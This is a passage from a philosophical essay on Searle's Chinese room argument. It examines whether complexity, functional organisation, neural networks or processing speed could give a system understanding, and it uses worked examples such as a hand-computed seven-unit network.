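McCarthy's point about codes suggests an objection to Searle's own use of the example. An interpretation that makes sense of a hundred Chinese answers will usually make sense of the next hundred. Somebody might find a way to read the stomach's contents as answers to questions about hamburgers, but the same reading probably wouldn't make sense of the contents after another meal. So the reason for crediting the Chinese system with understanding is weaker when applied to the stomach, though it may be a bad reason even for the Chinese system.

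### The liver as a counterexample

The argument is that the liver is highly complex but understands nothing, so complexity is not sufficient for understanding.

The first premise, that the liver is complex, is safe. An adult liver contains well over a hundred billion cells, more than the brain has neurons. It makes bile and the proteins that clot blood, stores sugar after a meal and releases it later, and breaks down alcohol and drugs, all at once, through reactions that regulate one another. The second premise, that the liver understands nothing, is nearly as safe. Someone who thinks that thermostats have beliefs might allow the liver a simple belief about blood sugar, but even that would not be understanding what a symbol means.

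If there is a threshold for understanding, it is not simply a number of working parts. A warehouse full of livers connected by blood vessels would contain far more cells and reactions than any brain, yet nobody would expect it to understand a conversation. A defender of complexity could still say that the liver isn't complex enough, but would have to mean something other than that it has too few parts.

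The liver also adapts. Surgeons can remove more than half of a healthy one, and the rest will grow back to nearly the original size within months. Its chemistry changes in response to the substances that reach it. The antibiotic rifampicin, for example, enters liver cells and binds to a protein that then switches on the gene for an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. After a week or two the cells contain much more of the enzyme and clear those drugs faster, which is why rifampicin can make the contraceptive pill fail. When the treatment stops, the enzyme gradually returns to its old level.

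The liver changes how it works in response to what it receives, and the change affects how it processes what arrives next. If any kind of adaptation were enough for understanding, the liver would understand something about the drug rifampicin. The example therefore also refutes a careless version of the learning reply, but not a more careful one on which only some kinds of learning produce understanding.

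### Size, description and organisation

Few of Searle's critics claim that any sufficiently complex thing understands, which a single counterexample would refute. They usually say that a system needs the right organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. But he thought a brain's "variable and flexible substructures" are what matter, and a neural network could share these. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland also accept that the room does not understand Chinese, because they think it uses the wrong kind of computation. The liver is not a counterexample to either view, because its organisation is suited to chemistry and nobody has suggested that it is also suited to language.

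"Complexity" can refer to a thing's size (its number of parts), how much it takes to describe it, or its organisation. Mathematicians measure descriptive complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the thing. The first trillion digits of pi have low descriptive complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a trillion coin tosses has about the highest descriptive complexity possible for a string of its length, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

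Functional organisation is which parts affect which others and what each contributes to the working of the whole. A radio and a bag of the same components, loose, are equal in size, and the jumble may take longer to describe, but only the radio can play a broadcast.

| | Size | Shortest full description | Functional organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion digits of pi | Large | Short | None |
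| A trillion coin tosses | Large | About as long as the record | None |
| Radio parts in a bag | Same as the radio | Perhaps longer than the radio's | Almost none |
| A liver | Over a hundred billion cells | Long | Elaborate, for chemistry |

Dada argues in *The Chinese Room Fallacy and Eliminative Materialism* that meaning is a function of "computational complexity". Computer scientists normally use this term for the time or memory that a problem requires, but Dada uses it for a kind of organisation: how deeply a system can process, abstract and recombine information through a hierarchy of levels. He also defines understanding as the ability to memorise basic principles, apply them to new cases and build on them. Given these definitions, it is unsurprising that understanding depends on complexity, and the claim is less bold than it may sound. Dada expects Searle to object that the definition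 of understanding leaves out consciousness. He replies that we judge whether people understand physics by whether they can solve physics problems. This reply reopens the dispute over whether good performance is enough for understanding.

### A table of every conversation

In 1956 McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine as an objection to judging machines by their performance alone. Ned Block developed the idea in 1981. The machine contains a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and sends back the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

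This table would pass Kugel's test, unlike a list of single questions and answers, because each entry covers a whole conversation. In some of these conversations, one speaker says that "bad" now means "good" and the other goes along with it.

The table would be absurdly large. For an exchange of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of these are gibberish. Shannon estimated that a letter of English carries about one bit of information, the figure McCarthy used for codes. A hundred words contain about 500 letters, so there would be roughly 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, plausible exchanges, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

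This table is far larger than any brain, but the machine only finds an entry and copies it out. Block concluded that the machine would pass the Turing test without being intelligent, and that a system's inner workings therefore matter as well as its behaviour. People on Searle's side reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. In *Concluding Remarks*, Whitmer imagines cutting open an apparently normal person and finding that the body is full of sand and operated remotely by extraterrestrials. He would then doubt that the person had thoughts, however good the conversation had been.

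The table also shows why descriptive complexity is the wrong measure. Suppose an ordinary program would give exactly the same answers. One could then describe the table by saying "run this program on every possible conversation and write down the results", which is hardly longer than the program itself. Yet the two work very differently. If the program stores in one place the fact that a restaurant has closed, that record can affect its answers about lunch, directions and the owner's mood. In the table, each of those answers is a separate entry, so correcting the fact would mean changing an astronomical number of entries.

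One objection to the example is that intelligent people would have had to choose the table's entries, so the answers do express understanding, as a letter expresses its writer's. Block agreed that any intelligence the machine displayed belonged to its programmers. A practical objection is that nobody could build the table. Any real machine that converses well must produce its answers without storing them all in advance, and that may require the kind of organisation that Clark and the Churchlands have in mind. Searle would agree that the table understands nothing, but he would say the same about a program that worked this way, since the man in the room could run either.

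### The cerebellum

The brain provides evidence that consciousness, at least, does not depend on the number of parts. Of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Yet people with severe damage to the cerebellum remain conscious. So do the very few people born without one, although they tend to be clumsy and late to walk and talk.

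In 2015, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch explained this contrast by how the neurons connect. The circuits of the cerebellum work largely independently, while regions of the cortex constantly exchange signals. Tononi and Koch support integrated information theory, which is disputed and holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole.

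Evidence about consciousness bears only indirectly on understanding. In an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle complained that Dennett had misread the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness. Searle said that it concerned meaning, and that the man does not understand Chinese "whether conscious or unconscious". But people born without a cerebellum, which normally holds most of the brain's neurons, do learn to talk and to follow what others say, so most of the brain's neurons seem unnecessary for understanding as well.

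Some people who emphasise organisation still agree with Searle about computers. Tononi and Koch think the relevant organisation has to exist in the physical machine. On their theory, an ordinary computer would have next to no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, because its circuits affect one another in a very different pattern from neurons. Clark, by contrast, thinks a program can supply the organisation that matters.

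### Turing's atomic pile

Quantity can still make a sudden difference when the parts interact in the right way. Turing illustrated this in 1950 by comparing a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons. In a small pile, too many of them escape and the reaction dies out, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above it and may produce a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether a machine could do the same.

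The arithmetic behind the comparison is simple. If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, and *r* is less than 1, the total number of ideas that follow from one suggestion, counting the suggestion itself, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ... = 1/(1 − *r*)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when *r* is 0.9, and 100 when *r* is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Small, steady increases in *r* therefore lead to an abrupt change, so it is a mistake to assume that adding more of something can never produce a new kind of behaviour.

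But the arrangement of the uranium matters as well as the amount, since the same quantity spread thinly over a field would never start a chain reaction. Turing's threshold is also not a threshold for understanding. If most people's minds are below critical size, as he believed, then minds below it can understand. His comparison might explain why some thinkers are so much more productive than others, but it presupposes that the mind already contains ideas.

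### Billions of pages

Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I* and argued in the commentary that complexity may seem irrelevant to understanding only because people cannot picture enough of it. Searle begins with a program like Schank's, which can answer a limited range of questions. Working through even that program by hand would take a person days, perhaps months. Searle then replaces it with a program that can pass the Turing test, without mentioning how much bigger it would have to be. Such a program would have to capture the whole mind and character of a Chinese speaker. Hofstadter and Dennett guessed that it would fill millions or billions of pages, and they thought that anyone who kept those pages in mind would see that nearly all the understanding was in them and hardly any in the man working through them.

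Hofstadter and Dennett compared Searle's Chinese room to one setting of a device with five knobs. The knobs control what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies the brain, how big it is, how big the "demon" who operates it is, and how fast the demon works. John Haugeland had proposed a very different setting, in which a woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain stimulates each neuron exactly when a signal should have reached it. It is natural to think that the woman still understands what people say to her, whether or not the demon does. Hofstadter and Dennett argued that readers respond differently to Searle's version because its demon is our size and speaks our language, so they take his point of view.

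The argument became bad-tempered. Searle had written of "bits of paper", but Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted him as writing of "a few slips". He took this to be a deliberate fabrication. In The New York Review of Books they apologised for the misquotation but denied that their case depended on it. Searle's paper also mentions a large ledger and data banks of Chinese symbols, so he had not described an almost empty room.

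Searle gave a fuller answer in *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), a review of a later book by Dennett. Smith reprints the review in *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*. Searle agreed that nobody could really carry out the program, but he pointed out that Einstein's thought experiment about clocks also uses a rocket nobody could build, one that travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light. He argued that the objection that the program is too complex for a person to run misses the point, which is that syntax is not sufficient for meaning.

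The comparison with Einstein's rocket is a good answer to the complaint that the room is impossible, but a less good answer to the complaint that we misjudge it. The equations of relativity determine what happens to the clock on the rocket, so nobody has to rely on an impression of the journey. The verdict that nothing in the room understands Chinese depends much more on our impression of the case, and an impression of a man with some papers is poor evidence about a system of a billion pages. Still, Hofstadter and Dennett give only a reason to distrust that verdict, not a reason to believe that something in the room understands Chinese.

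### Understanding as an emergent property

In a 2009 argument about possible worlds, Shaffer tries to avoid relying on intuitions about what is in the room. He thinks the usual versions of the systems reply assume what they need to prove, but that a weaker version succeeds because understanding could be an emergent property of complex symbol manipulation. The whole process would then have understanding even though none of its steps did.

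Donald Nute replied in 2011 that Shaffer had misread the scope of a premise about possibility. The objection's force depends on which of two claims Searle needs. The stronger claim is that a system running the program could never understand by virtue of running it. The weaker claim is that running the program does not guarantee understanding, which requires only one possible case in which the program runs and nothing understands. A world in which understanding does emerge would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one. Similarly, some tall people play basketball, but being tall does not guarantee that someone plays.

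Searle defined strong AI as the view that the right program is sufficient for understanding wherever it runs, so he needs only the weaker claim to refute it. But the weaker claim would not rule out understanding in actual machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002. They accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They thought he had not refuted "empirical strong AI", the thesis that people can build a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding.

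Shaffer's possible worlds do little to support the empirical thesis, which is the one that matters to someone who hopes that complexity will produce understanding. There are presumably also possible worlds in which understanding emerges from livers. To make emergence believable in this world, a defender would have to explain which features of a program produce understanding and why, as physicists can explain why water is liquid although no single molecule is.

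### More of the same

Searle is confident that no such explanation is coming because he thinks a more complex program contains only more of what a simple one contains. If no single rule contributes anything to meaning, a billion rules together won't either. Whitmer similarly argues that a computer knows nothing however much program we give it, because we cannot give it anything for its symbols to refer to.

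Dennett thought that this way of reasoning proves far too much. SWM (2010) quotes his reply in a post to a philosophy mailing list. An argument that begins with a little bit of brain activity that doesn't understand Chinese, and moves on to a slightly bigger bit that doesn't either, will end by denying that a whole brain understands it. Written out for neurons, it runs like this:

1. A single neuron does not understand Chinese.
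2. If a collection of neurons does not understand Chinese, adding one more neuron will not make it understand.
3. Therefore no collection of neurons understands Chinese, including the brain of a Chinese speaker.

The first premise is true, but the conclusion is false on any view on which brains understand, including Searle's, so the second premise must be false. Either one more neuron makes the difference at some point or, more plausibly, understanding increases by degrees too small to notice. How the neuron connects to the others will also matter, since a heap of unconnected neurons would understand no more than a warehouse of livers. If the premise fails for neurons, we can't assume without argument that it holds for rules.

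Gordon Swobe, who was arguing with SWM on the mailing list, objected that Dennett had tacitly assumed that a brain is a computer running software, which Searle denies. But the argument about neurons depends only on the fact that a brain consists of parts that do not understand anything. Swobe's objection has more force against the next step, from "more of the same worked for neurons" to "more of the same will work for programs", because what is added may differ between the two cases.

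Searle thought that neurons have causal powers that produce understanding when enough of them work together, but that a rule for moving symbols has no such power, so a billion rules have none either. He applied this even to a system that copies the brain's whole organisation. In his example, the man in the room operates a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons) in the brain of a Chinese speaker. When the man has turned the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He concluded that the pattern of connections leaves out what matters about a brain, and that neither size nor the right organisation is enough for understanding.

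The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's evidence has changed here. In the original room he could report that he himself would not understand Chinese, but with the pipes he relies on a general feeling that plumbing does not understand anything. In the early eighteenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz used the same feeling to reach the stronger conclusion that no machine could perceive. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside and would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find nothing that seemed to explain it any better. Since Searle believes that the brain is a machine and that it thinks, he cannot count the look of the parts as evidence against the pipes without also counting it against the brain.

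Searle therefore has to say what neurons have that pipes and computer chips lack. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the difficulty in 1980 by imagining that surgeons replace the cells of a person's brain, a few at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. The person would go on talking as before, because each chip sends the same signals as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn said that if Searle is right about causal powers, and if the chips lack them, the person would at some stage stop meaning anything by the words.

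Searle can accept this. He holds that understanding comes in degrees, so he can say that it fades as the chips replace the cells, and that the person's unchanged behaviour hides the loss. The example doesn't prove him wrong, but at every stage the person would say, in fluent Chinese, that they understood as well as ever. The commentary in *The Mind's I* criticised Searle for offering no clear way to tell when the meaning has gone. Without an account of which powers neurons have and how they produce understanding, he cannot say when understanding is lost, or show that it is lost at all.

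## A neural network worked by hand

Searle's water pipes copied the brain of a Chinese speaker connection by connection, which nobody can yet do. Neural networks are modeled more loosely on the brain. They consist of units joined by weighted connections and contain no instructions like "if this shape comes in, hand back that one". Some philosophers therefore think that Searle's argument doesn't apply to networks, even if it works against the kind of program he had in mind in 1980.

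### Seven units and ten weights

Each unit in a network multiplies the number it receives from each connected unit by the weight of that connection, then adds up the results. In the simplest networks, the unit switches on and sends out a 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Otherwise it stays off and sends out a 0. A positive weight helps switch the unit on, and a negative weight helps keep it off. Units in modern networks can usually send out many values besides 0 and 1, but most of their work is still computing weighted sums. The units form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next.

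Seven units are enough to answer the question of what a dog, a cat or a horse eats. Three input units receive the name of the animal as a pattern: "dog" is on, on, off; "cat" is off, on, on; and "horse" is on, off, on. They connect to two middle units, which connect to two output units, and every threshold is 1. The weights from the three input units are 2, 1 and −1 for the first middle unit, and −1, 1 and 2 for the second. The weights from the two middle units are −1 and 2 for the first output unit, and 2 and −1 for the second. When the input is "dog", the totals are:

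- First middle unit: (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 3, so it switches on.
- Second middle unit: (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 0, so it stays off.
- First output unit: (−1 × 1) + (2 × 0) = −1, so it stays off.
- Second output unit: (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 2, so it switches on.

The output is off, on, which is the pattern for "bones". The same sums give an answer for each of the other animals.

| Question and answer | Input units | Middle units | Output units |
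|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, bones | on, on, off | on, off | off, on |
| Cat, milk | off, on, on | off, on | on, off |
| Horse, hay | on, off, on | on, on | on, on |

Each of the seven units is on for exactly two of the three animals, so no unit stands for a dog, a cat or a horse. If anything in the network stands for a dog, it is a pattern across several units. No single weight stores the fact that horses eat hay, either. If the weight between the first input unit and the first middle unit is lowered from 2 to 0, the network still gives bones to the dog, but it gives milk to the horse.

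A person chose these ten weights, but a network normally gets its weights from training, which repeats a correction like the one the man in the room made to his two scores. He could work this network with a pencil too, and would know even less about what he was doing than he did with the Chinese characters, because a row of ons and offs doesn't look like a word.

### The luminous room

In January 1990, Scientific American published an article by Searle and a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubted that any program of the traditional kind would ever think. But they based their doubts on how badly such programs performed. By the late 1970s, bigger computers and longer programs were bringing smaller and smaller improvements. Signals travel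 about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs took far longer than an animal's visual system to recognise an object. Programs also needed an enormous store of facts, and the more facts they had, the longer they took to find the relevant ones.

The Churchlands thought that brains avoid these problems because they do so much at once. The eye sends the brain almost a million separate signals at the same time. In a network built from physical units, a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer to work than a layer of four, and losing a few connections barely changes the result. They described such a network as a device that turns one pattern of activity into another, and said that it might learn to manipulate symbols by rules but does not basically work that way. They concluded that Searle's Chinese room argument, even if sound, does not apply to such networks.

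Paul and Patricia Churchland did not think Searle's argument was sound. They complained that his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is so close to his conclusion that it provides 90 per cent of the support for it, and that the story of the room does not establish the premise. They imagined a similar argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black. A critic concludes that electromagnetic forces cannot be sufficient for light.

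The critic is wrong because the man waves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he moves it up and down once a second, the waves are about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the moon. No eye can detect them, but they are the same kind of thing as light. In the 1860s, though, Maxwell could not have convinced the critic by pointing at the dark room and insisting that it was full of very faint light. The Churchlands thought that defenders of traditional AI were in the same position with the Chinese room, which might contain meaning even though it appears to have none. They thought that what people find inconceivable often has nothing to do with what is true, and gave the example of the philosopher George Berkeley, who could not see how waves in the air could be sound.

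Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, answered that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which physicists could investigate to find out whether light was one of them. The 0s and 1s of a program have no such effects, and their formal properties are already well known, so he saw nothing left for research to discover. He allowed that his argument did not rule out a machine that gave off consciousness, as his own computers gave off heat and a hum, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. He again set such hardware effects aside as irrelevant to strong AI.

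The luminous room shows that an apparently empty room is poor evidence, which is all it needed to show, but it gives no reason to think that symbol manipulation produces meaning. Maxwell had such a reason for his own theory, because the speed he calculated for his waves matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has made a comparable discovery about understanding, and the Churchlands admitted that nobody yet knew how the brain manages meaning.

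### The Chinese gym

To argue that neural networks understand no more than other programs do, Searle replaced his room with a gym full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of a unit or a connection in a network. Together they answer Chinese questions correctly, although none of them knows any Chinese. He claimed that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either.

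Other writers had already imagined crowds acting as machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, published under the name A. Dneprov, in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small sums with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the whole population of China copying a brain by telephone. Whenever a citizen's phone rings, he or she calls the numbers on a list, and the pattern of calls matches the way neurons activate one another. Block asked whether the population could be in pain when no citizen was.

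Like Dennett, the Churchlands replied to the gym argument that single neurons understand nothing either. They also argued that Searle's gym was far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of more than 10³ connections each, so a crowd with one person for every connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If such a crowd did copy a human brain faithfully, the Churchlands thought we should assume that it would think unless we found a reason to believe otherwise.

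In 1984, David Cole reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it very hard to believe that releasing chemicals produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong to doubt it. The people in the gym might be equally bad judges of whether the system they are part of understands.

Searle granted that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, just as a brain has features that its neurons lack. But he said this possibility "has nothing to do with computation". A serial computer, which does one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel one can. In the small network above, the output is the same whether the man calculates the first middle unit's total and then the second's, or two people calculate them at the same time. When Searle wrote, most neural networks were programs running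 on serial computers. He argued that if the man in the room does the same computation as the gym and understands nothing as a result, then the computation is not what would make the gym understand.

This is a good answer to the claim that networks are exempt from his argument because they work in parallel. It leaves a defender of networks two options. One is to say that the physical arrangement of a real network matters, which gives up the idea that the right program is enough for understanding. The other is to deny that the man's failure to understand means there is no understanding, as defenders of the systems reply already do.

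### Copeland on simulations

Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), takes the second option and adds an objection that applies especially to networks. He describes the gym in more detail than Searle did. The players hand one another plastic tokens, green for connections with positive weights and red for negative ones, and the number of tokens represents the size of the weight. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, and a coach shouts out changes to the lists during training.

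Searle first infers from the players' ignorance that the gym does not understand Chinese, and then infers from this that the network the players are simulating does not understand it either. Copeland rejects both inferences. To illustrate the mistake of inferring something about a whole from one of its members, he points out that a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has.

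Copeland objects to the inference from the gym to the network by using Searle's own warning that a simulation can lack what the real thing has, as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. If the gym only simulates the network, we can't infer anything about the real network from the gym's failure to understand Chinese, just as we can't infer that real storms are dry from the dryness of a simulated one. Copeland says Searle makes the same mistake in his argument about serial computers, since the man who works through a network's calculations is also only simulating it.

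Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so if a device understands Chinese because of what it computes, an exact enough simulation will understand Chinese too. In that case, if the simulation didn't understand Chinese, we would have reason to doubt that the device does. But he denies that people with pockets full of tokens could exactly simulate a network that might have a thousand million million connections. If a defender of Searle stipulates that they succeed, Copeland replies that we are then imagining a world so unlike ours that we could put little trust in our intuitions about it.

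This objection keeps Searle's argument from applying to brains, and perhaps to machines built from physical units that vary continuously. It is much weaker for the neural networks people actually use, which run on digital computers. All their numbers have a limited number of digits, so a person following the same rounding rules could reproduce every one exactly. Someone who works through such a network on paper is running it, just as someone who adds two numbers on paper is adding. For these networks, Searle can apply his conclusion about the paper version to the electronic one. Only Copeland's other objection, about wholes and parts, remains, and it applies equally to the original Chinese room.

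### Weights with endless digits

Searle's claim that a serial computer can compute whatever a network can has an exception in theory. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks whose units feed back into one another and can take any value between 0 and 1. They proved that if all the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what ordinary computers can. But if a weight can be any real number, including one whose digits go on forever without a pattern, a network can compute things that no program can.

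The extra power comes from information stored in the digits. Suppose somebody lists all possible programs in order and writes a binary number whose first digit after the point is 1 if the first program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever, and so on down the list. By Turing's 1936 proof, no program can work out all these digits, but a network with this number as a weight could read them off. If the number begins 0.101, doubling it gives 1.01, and the 1 now left of the point is the answer for the first program. Removing that 1 and doubling again gives the answer for the second. Copeland recounts in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis had introduced machines with a comparable advantage, which could consult a device that answered questions no program can answer.

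None of this helps networks that run on digital hardware. A computer often stores a weight in 16 bits, which allow at most 65,536 values, all of them fractions. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem therefore implies that an ordinary program, or a man with enough paper, can do whatever such a network does. A weight in an analogue machine, such as a voltage, could in principle take values in between, but electrical noise would obscure all but the first few digits. It is also hard to see why the missing digits would matter to understanding. A machine that could determine which programs eventually stop would be very useful to mathematicians, but that ability would not bring it any closer to knowing what "hamburger" means.

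### Rules for units, meanings for patterns

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, gives a better reason for thinking that networks are different, one that does not depend on parallel hardware or unusual numbers. He accepts that Searle's argument is about networks too, since nearly all of them are programs. But he thinks the argument gets most of its force from a feature of traditional programs that networks lack.

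Chalmers starts from an ambiguity in the word "symbol". It can mean a computational token, which is any item that a program's rules operate on, or a representation, which is an item that stands for something. In a traditional program the same items are both. A program in LISP, a language that early AI researchers used heavily, might contain the token ELEPHANT, which the rules move around and the programmer intends to mean elephants. But the token itself has no connection with elephants. If the programmer replaced it everywhere with an unused label such as TEAPOT, the program would run exactly as before. He thinks this is why Searle's argument is persuasive, because moving a token around does not seem to give it a meaning.

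In a network, the rules operate on units and connections, while the things that might have meaning are patterns of activity across many units. Nobody claimed that the units mean anything, so Searle doesn't refute anyone by calling them meaningless. The patterns have an inner structure that affects what happens next. If someone swapped the middle patterns for "dog" and "cat" in the small network without changing the weights, the network would assign milk to the dog.

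Chalmers then questions the premise that syntax is never sufficient for semantics. If a syntactic system is one that follows rules without regard to meaning, then a brain is syntactic, because its neurons follow the laws of physics and respond to signals regardless of what the signals mean. Yet brains have meaningful thoughts. He therefore proposes a narrower principle, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics at the same level. This still counts against the LISP program, whose rules and meanings both belong to the token ELEPHANT, but not against the network, where any meaning belongs to a higher level than the rules.

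One objection is that a traditional program also has a lower level, since a computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits. Chalmers answers that those bits always move together, as a label, and any other string would serve as well. Each unit in a network's pattern, by contrast, has effects of its own. By the same test, he counts networks with one unit for each concept as symbolic, because their rules operate on the same items that represent, as in a traditional program.

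His comparison with labels is not quite fair. A particular pattern is indispensable only as long as the weights stay the same. If someone swaps the two middle units of the small network, along with all their connections, the pattern for "dog" becomes off, on and the pattern for "cat" becomes on, off, but every answer is still correct. So what matters must be something about how the patterns relate to one another and to the inputs and outputs, rather than the particular patterns themselves.

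Tokens in a traditional program have relations of this kind too. Chalmers considers the suggestion that these tokens get their meaning from how they interact, and calls it the most promising reply on behalf of symbolic programs. If it works, the difference between the two kinds of program is smaller than he first suggests. Networks still have one advantage, because training tends to give similar things similar patterns. A network can therefore respond sensibly to a new example whose pattern resembles those of examples it was trained on. The LISP tokens for "dog" and "wolf", however, are no more alike than those for "dog" and "teapot". Experiments are needed to find out how much the patterns in trained networks represent.

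Searle would also object to using the brain as a counterexample. He can agree that neurons obey the laws of physics but deny that this makes the brain a merely syntactic system, because those laws describe what particular materials do, while syntax in his sense does not depend on the material. Chalmers could answer that a running network is also a physical system, but this returns them to the argument over recipes and cakes.

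It is harder to say what would make a pattern mean anything without an interpreter. When Chalmers calls a pattern a representation, he means only that people interpret it as one, and he leaves open whether it also has a meaning of its own. In the small network, the words "dog" and "bones" came from the person who drew up the table. Someone else could label the same three rows as chess openings and the replies to them. McCarthy's point about codes suggests that relabelling would be much harder in a network with millions of patterns, but even if only one interpretation made sense, that would not show that the network itself understood it.

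Chalmers sets aside the idea that a connection to real dogs could supply what is missing, because Searle's argument concerns a kind of content that does not depend on surroundings. Searle held that a brain kept alive in a vat could have exactly the thoughts he had, although most of them would be false. If that is the kind of content in question, only the inner structure of the patterns could provide it, and Chalmers suggests that this possibility is worth investigating. He admits that how meaning could emerge from lower-level rules is a mystery, and adds that the human mind presents the same mystery.

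So Searle cannot prove that a network understands nothing just by pointing out that its rules ignore meaning. Chalmers has not shown that any network does understand, but he has moved the question from the items the rules operate on to the patterns they produce.

### Clark's fine-grained functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. Block objects that the population of China, connected by telephone, could reproduce all the right causes and effects, yet the network as a whole would apparently feel nothing.

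Clark answers this kind of objection by arguing that a program has to match a mind in fine detail, at about the level of the units in a neural network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended this view, called "microfunctionalism", in *Microcognition*, the 1991 book in which he agreed with Searle about Schank's program. A coarser description of a mind might mention only the belief that a restaurant has closed, the wish for lunch, and the decision to go elsewhere. A program could match that description with three stored sentences and a rule. Clark cites the philosopher William Lycan to support the view that a system that matches a mind only at this coarse level may have no experiences. He thinks this is a problem only for versions of functionalism that describe the mind too coarsely, and not for functionalism in general.

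This gives Clark a principled reason for saying that Schank's program understands nothing while a network might, but it does not help him answer Searle's gym example. Searle's players copy the network unit by unit, and Block's citizens copy a brain neuron by neuron, so both crowds have the fine-grained organisation that Clark asks for. If a network understands Chinese because of that organisation, a crowd that reproduces it exactly must understand Chinese too. Clark can accept this conclusion, as the Churchlands are willing to for a big enough crowd, but he cannot avoid it by appealing to the size of the parts.

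Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, proposes further restricting suitable models of the mind to systems that physically resemble the brain. This would exclude the man with his pencil, and probably also an ordinary computer running a neural network, which physically resembles a brain no more than a computer running a spreadsheet does. A defender of this restriction would need to explain why the physical arrangement matters when the calculations are the same, since functionalists have usually said that it doesn't.

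### Five hundred years for a word

The small network has ten weights, and the man needs twenty operations to work through it: ten multiplications, six additions and four comparisons with a threshold. Two operations per weight is also a reasonable estimate for a language model, which spends most of its time multiplying weights by other numbers and adding up the results. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 16 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the man does one operation a second and never sleeps, this takes him

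16,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 seconds in a year ≈ 500 years

An answer of a hundred tokens would take him 50,000 years. This estimate is optimistic, because few people can multiply two long decimals in a second, and the model needs extra calculations when the text is long. A modern graphics processor can produce a token from a model of this size in about a hundredth of a second, so the man is more than a trillion times slower. He could recruit a gym full of people and give each of them one weight. The model has roughly as many weights as there are people alive, so he would need the population of one Earth rather than ten thousand.

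Dennett thought slowness on this scale matters. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is changing around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Steven Pinker made a similar point with the luminous room. People stop calling electromagnetic waves light when the waves are slowed enough, and Pinker thought Searle had slowed the mind's computations until people stopped calling them understanding.

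Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), because he found no necessary condition on thought or consciousness that extreme slowness would violate. His paper mainly argued against the claim that running a program could make something conscious, so he was not trying to defend thinking machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

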